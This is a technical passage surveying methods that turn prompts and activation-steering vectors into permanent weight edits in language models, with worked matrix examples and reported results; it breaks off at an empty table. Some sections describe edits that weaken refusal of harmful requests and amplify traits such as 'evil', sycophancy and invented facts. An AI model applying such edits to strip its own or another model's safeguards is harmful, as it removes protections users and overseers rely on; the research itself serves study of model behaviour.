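
```
       1  [ 0 ]              [  0    0 ]
ΔW =  ——— [ 1 ]  [ 2  0 ] =  [ 0.5   0 ]
       4
```

The edited matrix maps (2, 0) to (2, 1), as required. The edit doesn't change the output for (0, 2), because (0, 2) is orthogonal to a. It adds (0, 2) to the output for (4, 0) and (0, −1) to the output for (−2, 0). The prompt might have affected these three inputs quite differently, but the formula uses no information about them.

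In a real transformer, the skip connection also carries a′ − a past the MLP, so the edit must also add this vector to the block's output. Dherin and colleagues liken the matrix part of the edit to rank-one fact edits and the vector part to steering vectors. They checked the full edit on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the block outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

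*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position and to the usual form of layer normalization, though each position needs its own update. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers current designs, which often have no bias vector to hold the second part. In Llama-style models, another rank-one change, to the write matrix W_2, can hold it instead.

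Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, with a prompt asking for a Martian weather forecast from an annoyed robot. For every new token, they computed weight updates for all layers, removed the prompt and compared the predictions. In 32-bit arithmetic, every token matched. In the 16-bit format that models commonly use, 87.5% matched, because the formula divides by numbers that can be close to zero. A more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%.

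Expressing a prompt's effect as a weight update saves no computation, since computing the update requires running the prompt first. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show that the model carries out a hidden learning procedure. Dherin and colleagues rewrite the effect of successive prompt tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that one can write any series of additive changes this way by choosing a suitable loss for each step.

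Their comparison with real fine-tuning is more informative. They gave a transformer trained on linear regression the same examples either in its prompt or as training data for its MLP weights. Both reduced test error in similar ways. At least on this simple task, the weight changes computed with the formula stayed closely aligned with those found by gradient descent.

### One edit for many inputs

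A permanent edit needs one ΔW for all tokens. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, fit it by least squares. For token i, let aᵢ be the activation without the instruction and δᵢ the shift that the instruction causes. The best constant vector and the best matrix are

```
thought vector:   (1/n) Σ δᵢ
thought matrix:   (Σ W δᵢ aᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢ aᵢᵀ)⁻¹
```

The thought vector is an ordinary steering vector, so averaging gives the best single vector to add everywhere, in the least-squares sense. Mazzawi and colleagues also allow a penalty on the size of the matrix. With this penalty, the formula is the same as MEMIT's except that a multiple of the identity replaces the covariance of the old keys, so it contains no information about which other inputs to protect.

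The vector and the matrix suit different kinds of shift. Suppose, with W still the identity, that an instruction adds (0, 1) to each of the inputs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The thought vector (0, 1) matches all three shifts exactly. No matrix can do this, because the third input is the sum of the first two, so the shift a matrix gives it must be the sum of their shifts. The best matrix adds (0, 2/3), (0, 2/3) and (0, 4/3). If the instruction instead adds (0, 1) to the first input, (0, −1) to the second and nothing to the third, the shifts average to zero and the thought vector does nothing, while a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5) fits all three exactly.

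Mazzawi and colleagues tested their method on Gemma 3 1B. For most tasks, they ran 5 to 10 examples with and without the instruction. They fit the updates one layer at a time, using the patched weights from earlier layers when fitting the next. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for translation, which is scored by similarity in meaning.

| Task | Original model with the instruction | Patched model without it |
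|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate Spanish words | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up an entry in a new 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |
| The same, with reworded questions | not reported | 42.7 |

The patch also worked about as well as the instruction at making the model remove toxicity from comments. With the patch, 6.2% of the rewrites were toxic, against 6.7% with the instruction, though the patch's rewrites were less faithful to the reference versions. The model can already add, translate and rewrite when asked, so the patch only has to select the task. The dictionary is new information, and the patch stored it in a form that depended heavily on the wording of the question. The capitals task doesn't fit this division, since the model already knew most of the capitals. The five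 examples used for that task may have been too few.

The method uses no gradient steps but still involves some search. The step size, the penalty and the number of passes are adjustable. For arithmetic, Mazzawi and colleagues took ten steps, tested after each one on 20 new problems and reported the best result.

### Small changes to activations and weights

We can also convert a weight change into an activation change. For a particular input X, changing the weights by ΔW shifts the matrix's output by ΔW X, so adding ΔW X to the output while the model runs has the same effect. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) reports nearly identical accuracy after converting finished weight updates into such shifts.

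Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked when a shift can stand in for fine-tuning more generally. In most current models, an MLP block turns its input h into W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h), where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W_d is the down-projection, and the vector it multiplies is m. A small shift Δh in the input and a small change in the weights then alter the output by approximately

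```
shift:     W_d[ p ⊙ (W_g Δh)  +  q ⊙ (W_u Δh) ]
weights:   W_d[ p ⊙ (ΔW_g h)  +  q ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ]  +  ΔW_d m
```

with p = φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h and q = φ(W_g h). These are first-order approximations, which leave out squares and products of the small changes. The bracketed parts are equal if W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h.

The formula of Dherin and colleagues converts any Δh into weight changes that satisfy these equations at one input. But W_g and W_u usually have several times more rows than columns, so the equations outnumber the entries of Δh, and most weight changes have no Δh that matches them exactly.

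The last term, ΔW_d m, comes from changing the write matrix. A shift before the MLP produces no matching term, but a shift after the MLP can supply any output vector directly. Adila and colleagues prefer to apply the shift after the whole block, once the skip connection has added the earlier stream back in.

Adding a constant vector directly after the MLP is equivalent to adding it after the block, because the order of addition doesn't matter. The two sites differ when the shift depends on the activations. A function placed directly after the MLP can only use the MLP's output, while one placed after the block can also use the outputs of attention and earlier layers. In a Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the block's, so the first function has no access to much of the stream.

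### Functions that only one of them can express

Even when steering is applied after the whole block, it can have a different effect from a weight change. Adila and colleagues consider a block that computes x + W_2F(x), where F is a fixed nonlinear function. Changing W_2 affects only the second term. Linear steering multiplies the whole sum by a matrix, so it changes both terms.

A one-dimensional case makes this concrete. Let the block compute x + ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

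| | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original block | 2 | −1 |
| Weight change: x + α ReLU(x) | 1 + α | −1 |
| Steering: β(x + ReLU(x)) | 2β | −β |
| Both: β(x + α ReLU(x)) | β(1 + α) | −β |

The weight change with α = 0 gives outputs 1 and −1 at x = 1 and x = −1. Steering can't produce this pair because its first output is always −2 times its second. Steering with β = −1 gives −2 and 1, which the weight change can't produce because it doesn't change the output at x = −1. The absolute value of x, with outputs 1 and 1, requires both steering with β = −1 and the weight change with α = −2.

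The proposition applies to one block whose F stays fixed. Changing the weights inside F, or in later layers, would give the weight edit more options. When Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter and a steering function together, the two learned nearly the same directions unless a constraint kept their outputs orthogonal. With the constraint, the combination performed better than either one alone in several tests but not all.

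### What the trained shifts show

In their main experiment, Adila and colleagues add a low-rank linear function of the stream after every block. On six reading, reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy of this method differed from that of full fine-tuning by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, in models of one to eight billion parameters. The added functions had about 0.04% as many parameters as the model. LoRA, with roughly ten times as many trainable parameters, did worse than this method on the two smallest models but better on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

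Adila and colleagues found these shifts by gradient descent, trying five learning rates for each configuration. Their result shows that a small shift in activations is enough to do what fine-tuning does on these tasks, but not that a formula can find the shift. Their theoretical target is the difference between the hidden states of the fine-tuned and original models, so computing it also requires fine-tuning the model first.

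The form that needed training was also richer than a typical steering vector. Training one constant vector per layer instead left an average gap of 1.7 to 4.7 points to full fine-tuning. A constant vector can become a bias, but a function of the stream is an extra component that can't simply be merged into the original matrices.

### Where the match breaks down

A single gated neuron shows how the equivalence fails. Let its output be ReLU(gh) × uh, where h is the input and the weights g and u both equal 1. The neuron then returns h² for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. We can add s either to the input or to both weights.

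| Input h | Change s | Original output | Input shifted | Weights changed | First-order estimate for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 9 | 9.61 | 10.89 | 9.6 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At h = 1, the two changes have the same effect. The first-order estimate is good when the change is small but poor when it is large. At h = 3, the weight change has about three times the effect of the shift, because its effect grows with the input. At h = −1, the shift makes the input positive and switches the neuron on, while larger weights leave it off.

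Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may fail for large changes. As evidence that it holds in practice, they report that linear steering functions did about as well as nonlinear ones on a reasoning benchmark, in Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. This is weaker support than it seems, because training adjusts a linear function to work in the full nonlinear model, so the function can succeed even where the first-order estimate is wrong.

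Varying inputs are a problem especially for constructed edits, because the measurements may not cover the activations that occur in the edited model. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *BaseRSI* with Qwen3.8-27B, a model that handles both images and text. The model proposed 269 additions to its own requests. Two passed testing, a closer view of the image and a procedure for counting, and Zhang and colleagues wrote both into the weights.

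For the counting procedure, the researchers measured the instruction's effect at each block while holding the response's incoming activations fixed. They then used regression to predict this effect from the MLP's input and stored the fit in a few neurons per block. With only the edit for the closer view, the model averaged 68.0% on five visual benchmarks. Adding the average effect raised this to 68.5%, while adding the input-dependent fit raised it to 72.1%. Neurons with random output vectors gave 67.9%. The instruction's effect therefore varied too much between inputs for an average to capture it.

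The edit also changed the text the model wrote, which changed the activations at later tokens. When Zhang and colleagues fit the edit only on responses written with the instruction present, accuracy was 70.8%. The full method reached 72.1% by refitting the edit over several rounds on the edited model's own responses. They chose the edit's strength by searching a small set of values, and fixing it at 1 instead lowered accuracy to 68.4%.

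Zhang and colleagues also replaced the regression with gradient descent, training the same neurons to close the same gaps, and nearly matched the closed-form result. Training the model to match only the final output of its instructed version gained less than half as much as the full method. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a measured target at every block, and using a formula rather than gradient descent to find the weights made little difference.

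## How is a contrast between activations turned into a permanent edit?

A steering vector can serve as the output direction of a permanent edit, but it doesn't determine which inputs should trigger the edit or how strong the edit should be. Methods for embedding a steering vector in the weights differ mainly in where this information comes from.

### Measuring a difference of means

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, measured a direction for brevity in five chat models. They took questions that invite long answers and ran each model on them with and without a request for a very brief summary. At each layer, they recorded the residual stream h at the end of the prompt and computed

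```
v = (mean of h with the request) − (mean of h without it)
u = v / ‖v‖
```

Dividing by the length of v discards the size of the difference, so the strength of the edit has to come from elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues measure the output of each attention or MLP block instead of the whole residual stream. They group the model's own responses by what the model did, then average the output over the tokens in each group. For reasoning length, they compare the shortest 5% of a model's solutions to school math problems with the longest 5%. Perin and colleagues' training-free task vectors start from a similar average. Some other edits take u from the unembedding.

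A difference of means contains everything that differs between the groups on average, so the brevity vector may partly represent the presence of an instruction, and the vector for short reasoning may partly represent easy problems. A single direction can still have a large effect. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one direction.

### Adding a constant or scaling what is there

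The simplest permanent edit adds αv to a layer's bias, the constant vector that some layers add to their output. If a layer has no bias, the edit requires a new parameter, because multiplying by a weight matrix cannot add a constant.

The projection edit replaces W with W − uuᵀW and needs no bias. The edited matrix's output has no component along u, because uᵀ(W − uuᵀW) = uᵀW − uᵀW = 0. Multiplying uuᵀW by a factor a adjusts the strength of the edit, so a = 0.5 halves the component and a negative a amplifies it. The table shows how each edit changes the component along u for three possible outputs.

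| Edit | Output of 3 | Output of 0 | Output of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2u to the bias | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Remove u (a = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halve u (a = 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Amplify u (a = −0.5) | 4.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

Only the bias edit can add a trait to a layer's output that has none of it, but it also adds the trait to outputs where it is already strong. Amplification strengthens negative values as well as positive ones, so it pushes some outputs further from the trait.

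Glass and colleagues used amplification to make answers shorter. When they amplified u equally in all layers at full strength, the models produced degenerate text. They then had an optimizer try 200 combinations of direction and layer strengths, looking for short answers with little change in the model's predictions on 100 unrelated prompts. With the chosen settings, the average answer to a request for brevity fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. The formula for the edit is closed-form, but choosing its settings this way takes a substantial search.

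### Removing a trait with the least change

A projection edit may remove more than the trait. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose et al., 2023) derives the smallest change that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a trait.

They first proved that a trait is undetectable to linear classifiers if and only if the activations with and without it have the same mean. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's mean. If the means are equal, both groups get the same average score, and under any convex loss the classifier can't do better than a constant guess. Erasing the difference of means is therefore enough to hide the trait from linear classifiers.

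Many matrices erase it. LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. For a single yes-or-no trait, with μ the mean activation and Σ the covariance, the solution reduces to

```
x  →  x − v (Σ⁻¹v)ᵀ(x − μ) / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)
```

This has the same form as ROME's formula, with v as the key, zero as the value and the identity as the original matrix. Multiplying a write matrix by the matrix part and putting the remaining constant in a bias makes the change permanent.

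Let v = (1, 1) and Σ = diag(4, 1), so that activations vary more along the first coordinate. Then Σ⁻¹v = (0.25, 1), and the two ways of erasing v are

```
LEACE:  [  0.8  −0.8 ]      projection:  [  0.5  −0.5 ]
        [ −0.2   0.2 ]                   [ −0.5   0.5 ]
```

LEACE and the projection both map (1, 1) to zero, but the average squared change is 1.6 for LEACE and 2.5 for the projection. LEACE measures the trait mostly by the second coordinate, where unrelated variation is small, so it disturbs less of the unrelated variation in the first coordinate.

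*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ordinary projection is the best possible eraser when the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, meaning they vary equally in every direction and without correlation. Subtracting the component along u twice instead of once reverses its sign, which can switch one concept to its opposite. To test what happens when the assumption about mean and covariance fails, the paper compares this plain reversal with its LEACE counterpart in an image generator. Both turned horses into motorcycles, but the plain version altered pictures of cows more, with a distance of 42.7 from the original images compared with 25.2 for the LEACE version.

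Both versions also damaged pictures of motorcycles, because a reversal works in both directions. Gaintseva and colleagues' method instead maps the horse direction to the motorcycle direction, rather than to the negative of the horse direction. In ROME's terms, horse is the key and motorcycle is the value. The score for how well pictures matched a request for a motorcycle fell from 70.7 to 52.9 with reversal but stayed at 70.7 with their method.

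There was a similar difference in language. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the paper's method lowered average toxicity from 0.371 to 0.281 and left the score for unrelated concepts almost unchanged. At the same nominal strength, plain reversal did not reduce toxicity and lowered the score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11.

*LEACE* guarantees only that linear classifiers cannot detect an erased trait. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover it. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so the guarantee does not extend to the model's behavior.

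### A separate strength for each component

Steer2Edit, Sun and colleagues' method from February 2026, gives each attention head and each MLP neuron its own rank-one edit λukᵀ. It derives λ, u and k from v, the mean difference for the block containing that head or neuron.

The edit should change the output only along v, so u has to be v divided by its length.

To choose the input direction k, Sun and colleagues assume that the component already responds to the right inputs. For an input h, the component's output along v is s(h) = vᵀWh, and the edit adds an amount proportional to kᵀh. They choose k to maximize the correlation between these two quantities. Since s(h) is the inner product of h with Wᵀv, the correlation is perfect when k points in the direction of Wᵀv.

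Substituting u and k back into the edit gives

```
ΔW = λukᵀ = (λ / ‖Wᵀu‖) uuᵀW
```

Steer2Edit uses the partial projection edit with a different strength for each component, so it improves on a uniform projection mainly in how it distributes the strength. For a single MLP neuron, k has only one entry, so its formula determines only a sign.

The strength depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's average output. Steer2Edit chooses all the strengths together to maximize

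```
Σ gλ − ρ( α Σ|λ| + ((1 − α)/2) Σλ² )
```

The first term rewards strengthening components that write along v and weakening those that write against it. The penalty limits the total size of the edit, and its absolute-value part sets weak edits to zero. The solution is

```
λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))
```

With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, components with g = 0.5, 0.1 and −0.35 get strengths of 1, 0 and −0.5.

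Sun and colleagues tested these choices by multiplying a score for the target behavior by a score for general ability and averaging over six models. The full method scored 0.427. The allocation of strength mattered more than the input direction. Using the average input for k lowered the score to 0.309, while editing all components instead of a selected few lowered it to 0.076. Removing the normalization from g lowered it to 0.039, because layers with large outputs then received most of the edit.

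### Does the edit outperform steering?

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three activation-steering methods on safety, truthfulness and reasoning length, using two models for each. Safety meant refusing harmful requests that attackers had disguised, and truthfulness meant giving a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. They varied each method's strength and plotted the target behavior against accuracy on unrelated tasks. At matched accuracy, Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering method by 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening the reasoning.

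Matched accuracy can still be lower than the unedited model's accuracy. In Llama 3 8B, the edit raised truthful preference from 40.3% to 53.1% but lowered general accuracy from 65.8% to 62.7%. In a Qwen reasoning model, the edit shortened the average reasoning to 3,467 tokens, with 79.0% accuracy. A variant with a different k averaged 5,351 tokens and scored 88.0%, so shortening the reasoning probably reduced accuracy considerably.

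The comparison also favors Steer2Edit because it could adapt more than the steering methods. It selects from hundreds of thousands of components and has three tuned settings, while two of the steering methods act at a single fixed layer and barely shortened the reasoning. Steer2Edit's successful edits for reasoning length were spread over MLP neurons in many layers, whereas those for safety and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads. Part of the gain may therefore come from editing many places, which steering could also do with a separate strength for each component.

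### What a mean difference cannot contain

Averaging loses information about which features occurred together. Suppose a developer wants long answers to hard questions and short answers to easy ones. Let the first coordinate be 1 for a hard question and −1 for an easy one, and the second be 1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one. The desired cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the undesired cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. No constant vector can make length depend on difficulty, because it is the same for every question.

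The product of the two coordinates does separate the groups, since it is 1 for the desired cases and −1 for the others. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, use this kind of information. They fit a quadratic probe, a classifier that can multiply pairs of features:

```
f(x) = xᵀQx + wᵀx + c
```

Moving x along the gradient of f raises the score. The gradient is 2Qx + w, so the direction of the edit depends on x. It is also a matrix times x plus a constant, which means that ordinary weights can hold it. If x = Wh + b is the output of a layer, the new weights are

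```
W_new = (I + 2αQ)W
b_new = (I + 2αQ)b + αw
```

When Q = 0, the edit is a constant bias. Zhu and Khalili prove that quadratics are the most complex smooth probes whose gradient can be written as a fixed matrix and bias. With a cubic probe, the model would have to recompute the direction at every token.

If the activations in each group follow a normal distribution, Q and w have closed forms, and the direction becomes

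```
Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − x) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − x)
```

where μ₊ and Σ₊ are the mean and covariance with the trait, and μ₋ and Σ₋ are those without it. If both covariances are the identity, x cancels and the difference of means remains. In one dimension, let the trait group have mean 2 and variance 1 and the other group have mean 0 and variance 4. The direction is then 2 − 0.75x. It pushes an activation of 0 upward by 2α but pulls one of 4 back by α, while a mean difference would push both upward equally.

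Zhu and Khalili tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, by steering one attention head in Llama 2 7B. Their main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. The quadratic edit scored 20.4%, compared with 18.8% for a difference of means and 13.3% for a linear probe. When they replaced the edit's input-dependent direction with its average over the training examples, the score fell to 13.5%, so the advantage over a constant direction from the same probe came from adapting to the input. However, the quadratic edit raised the model's prediction loss on ordinary text more than the difference of means did (2.41 against 2.17).

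The method also lowered the measured preference for sycophantic answers, those that tend to agree with the user, by 0.078, compared with 0.040 for a difference of means. The method used a probe fitted by gradient descent, but a version computed from the two groups' means and covariances still lowered the preference by 0.056.

A quadratic probe's gradient can't change only one of two interacting features, because Q is symmetric. In the example of hard questions, the gradient adds the difficulty coordinate to the length coordinate, as intended, but it also adds length to difficulty. The model may then treat a hard question with a short answer as easier.

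Zhu and Khalili also note that the edit can be built exactly into the weights when it applies to the output of a linear layer, but not when it applies to the residual stream, because the skip connection has no weights to change. A full projection avoids this problem because removing u twice is the same as removing it once. Editing every matrix that writes to the stream therefore has the same effect as removing u from the stream at every layer.

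### Using a trained probe

A linear probe and a difference of means generally point in different directions. Suppose two normally distributed groups have a difference of means v = (1, 1) and the same covariance Σ = diag(4, 1). The best linear classifier then points along Σ⁻¹v = (0.25, 1), which gives the first coordinate less weight because it is noisier. This direction is better for detecting the trait, but v is how activations with the trait differ on average. LEACE uses Σ⁻¹v on the input side and v on the output side. The difference between the two directions may explain why the linear probe did worse than the difference of means on TruthfulQA when Zhu and Khalili added the probe direction to the output.

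In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) add a probe to the MLP's input weights. They train a linear classifier p by gradient descent to recognize a behavior from the model's average hidden state, then add αp to selected rows of the MLP's gate matrix W_g. Each row determines how strongly one neuron responds to the incoming stream, so adding αp makes that neuron more active when the stream points along p. They select the 16,384 rows, out of about 352,000, that point most nearly opposite to p. The neurons for these rows are usually inactive during the unwanted behavior, and the edit switches them on.

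This is also a rank-one edit in each layer, where k is p and u has a one for each selected neuron and zeros elsewhere. Unlike Steer2Edit, the method doesn't measure what the selected neurons write to the stream.

Wang and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 7B respond less negatively to negative text. The first two columns are in percent, and higher is better.

| Model | Neutral or positive responses | General ability | Perplexity |
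|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.4 | 35.9 | 6.10 |
| Model Surgery | 54.8 | 34.0 | 6.75 |
| Task vector | 52.0 | 33.5 | 6.74 |
| LoRA | 56.8 | 20.4 | 18.71 |

The edit had nearly as large an effect as LoRA and did much less damage. But LoRA training doesn't normally triple a model's perplexity, so the damage was probably due more to the training data or settings than to fine-tuning itself.

In a separate test on toxic prompts, the edit reduced measured toxicity from 51.4% to 5.2%. Replacing the probe with a random vector reduced toxicity only to 41.2%, while adding the real probe to randomly chosen rows reduced it to 15.0%. Most of the effect therefore came from the probe's direction, though choosing the rows helped. Adding the probe to the write matrix instead left toxicity at 26.0%, so a direction that works well for triggering neurons can work less well as their output.

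### Does later fine-tuning undo the edit?

Glass and colleagues tested whether embedded steering survives further training. They made two separate edits to each of five models, one amplifying brevity and one weakening refusal. They then trained all the weights of each edited model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used about 262,000 general examples, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewarded responses that a second model rated highly. The table gives averages over the five models.

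| Measurement | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

Both edits survived RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning reversed much of the refusal edit, probably because the data contained examples of refusal but little that opposed brevity. The same training barely changed refusal in unedited models (90% to 94%).

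To find out whether the training had reversed the weight changes too, Glass and colleagues measured how much of the original weight along u had returned:

```
           ‖uᵀW_after‖ − ‖uᵀW_edited‖
recovery = —————————————————————————————
           ‖uᵀW_original‖ − ‖uᵀW_edited‖
```

The vector uᵀW lists how strongly each input feature makes the matrix write along u. Recovery averaged 0.4% over all 20 runs and 1.0% for the refusal edit after supervised fine-tuning, where the behavior had returned most. No run reached 2%. Training changed the weights along u 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but the new weights responded to different input features from the ones the edit had removed. Their average cosine similarity with the original pattern was only 0.07.

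The low recovery is less surprising because fine-tuning changed the weights so little. Along a random direction, the change was only about 0.55% of the original weight, whereas a full projection edit removes 100% of the weight along u. Such a small change could hardly have reversed the edit, yet it restored much of the behavior.

The clearest example is SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model. Its brief answers averaged 126.5 tokens originally, 72.1 after the brevity edit and 128.2 after supervised fine-tuning. No brevity run with supervised fine-tuning reversed more than 0.1% of the edit. Training therefore returned the answer length close to its original value through other weight changes, leaving almost all of the edit in place.

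Glass and colleagues did not trace how the behavior returned. They measured only the attention and MLP write matrices, so the important changes could be in the matrices that read from the stream. They also did not test whether applying the same steering vector again would suppress the restored behavior, which would show whether that behavior still depended on u.

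## Do constructed edits match trained ones on character traits?

Character traits allow an unusually direct comparison because researchers can train one edit and calculate another from the same responses. Perin and colleagues did this for three traits. Their constructed edits did about as well as trained ones at making two models flatter users or invent facts, but worse at making them "evil". The constructed edits usually did less damage to general knowledge, but not to mathematical ability. Some of the trained edits were probably weaker than they needed to be.

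### Adding and subtracting trained deltas

The trained methods in this comparison come from task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts task vectors, the differences between fine-tuned and original weights. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights. This edit reduced the original model's share of toxic outputs to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning directly on non-toxic comments reduced the share to 1.8%, and a random vector with the same size in each layer had no effect.

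Task vectors can also be added together. When Ilharco and colleagues added the vectors for pairs of image-classification tasks, the resulting models kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models. A single model with the vectors for all eight of their tasks kept 91.2%. Vectors for different tasks were nearly orthogonal, which probably limited interference.

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed. A model trained on malicious answers also picks up their length, format and subject matter. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, reduce this problem by training two models, one on responses with a trait and one on responses with its opposite, and subtracting the weights of one from the other. They call this contrastive weight steering:

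```
w = θ₊ − θ₋
```

Suppose both runs raise a weight by 4 for reasons unrelated to the trait, while the trait adds 1 in the first run and subtracts 1 in the second. The weight rises by 5 in the first run and by 3 in the second, and the difference of 2 comes from the trait alone. Subtracting mean activations cancels shared features in the same way.

The model generates its own training data by answering simple questions under a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that asks for the trait or its opposite. Fierro and Roger remove the prompt before training, so the model learns to behave that way without it.

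Activation steering had little effect on sycophancy questions that differed more from the training data than those in earlier tests. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of answers and not only their tone. Steering toward "evil" through the weights also carried over better to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions than activation steering did. When the model reasoned before answering, activation steering produced more mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer than weight steering did.

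In another test, Fierro and Roger took a model that had learned never to refuse school math problems and tried to make it refuse harmful requests written as math problems, using only a narrow set of plainly harmful questions. Weight steering succeeded and activation steering failed, though mixing the refusals into the training data also worked surprisingly well.

These tests compared a trained weight edit with a measured activation vector, so the results can't show whether training or editing weights instead of activations made the difference.

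### Measured and trained vectors of the same form

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) always intervened in the same way, by adding a constant vector to the residual stream at one layer. They obtained that vector either from a difference of means or by gradient descent. They took their tests from Persona Vectors, a 2025 benchmark that Perin and colleagues also use. It covers evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which here means inventing facts. A second language model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

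The table gives the average trait score when each method is just strong enough to bring coherence down to 80.

| Source of the constant vector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained to predict the responses that a trait prompt produces | 88.4 | 69.5 |
| Trained to match the activations that a trait prompt produces | 89.0 | 71.6 |

Training the vector made a large difference in Llama and none in Qwen. At the higher coherence that prompting reaches, the measured vector scored lower in both models, with 30.2 against 44.0 and 50.1 in Llama and 34.8 against 51.8 and 48.8 in Qwen. Heyman and Vandeputte applied the measured vector only to response tokens and the trained ones to the question as well, but this choice made little difference elsewhere in their experiments. A difference of means can therefore be a poor direction even when a good one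 of the same form exists.

Steering the model with a prompt shifted the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, which a constant vector can't do. Training a small function to set the steering strength at each token raised the score at coherence 80 to 98.8 in Llama and 83.3 in Qwen.

The strength of a rank-one weight edit also varies from token to token, because it depends on kᵀh. If k is well chosen, the edit may therefore do better than ordinary steering with the same measured direction.

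### Calculating the edit from forward passes

Perin and colleagues call their constructed edits training-free task vectors. To edit a write matrix W, they take the difference of means at its output and normalize it to a unit vector s̄, which is the output side of the edit.

The input side comes from the singular value decomposition of W, which writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The input directions vᵢ have length one and are perpendicular to one another. So are the output directions uᵢ. The number σᵢ is the factor by which W stretches an input that points along vᵢ. If μ is the average input to the matrix, the edit is

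```
ΔW = α s̄ qᵀ     with     q = Σ sign(μᵀvᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ
```

Each piece of W keeps its input direction and stretching factor, but its output now points along s̄. The signs make every piece push the average input toward the trait.

For example, let W = diag(3, 1), μ = (1, −2) and s̄ = (0, 1). The input directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with stretching factors 3 and 1. Since μ is positive along the first direction and negative along the second, q = (3, −1). With α = 1, the edit is

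```
        [ 0 ]               [ 0   0 ]
s̄qᵀ  =  [ 1 ]  [ 3  −1 ] =  [ 3  −1 ]
```

Perin and colleagues prove three properties, which this example illustrates.

The edit has the same norm as W when α = 1. The squared entries of W sum to 9 + 1 = 10, and so do those of the edit. The coefficient α therefore sets the edit's size as a fraction of W's, so the same value can be used for layers whose weights differ in scale. The chosen values were between 0.03 and 0.05.

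The edit moves the average input toward the trait. Multiplying the edit by μ gives (0, 5), which is 5s̄. In general, the factor multiplying s̄ is Σ σᵢ|μᵀvᵢ|, which can't be negative.

If two traits share the same q, the sum of their edits equals the edit for the sum of their steering vectors. Perin and colleagues measure μ separately for each trait, so the equality is only approximate in practice.

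The proofs guarantee a push toward the trait only for the average input. In the example, the input (1, 3) doesn't move, and (−1, 2) moves by −5s̄, away from the trait. The formula also uses only the signs of μ's entries, so an average input of (10, −0.1) would produce the same edit as (1, −2). Whether q selects suitable tokens in a real model therefore has to be tested empirically.

### Amplifying a trait

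Perin and colleagues edited the attention output projections in a range of middle and late layers. They trained the task vectors and contrastive weight steering with LoRA, using the same filtered responses, and rejected any setting that brought average coherence below 70. Each table cell lists the trait score, then accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and GSM8K (school math problems).

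| Model and trait | Original model | Constructed edit | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
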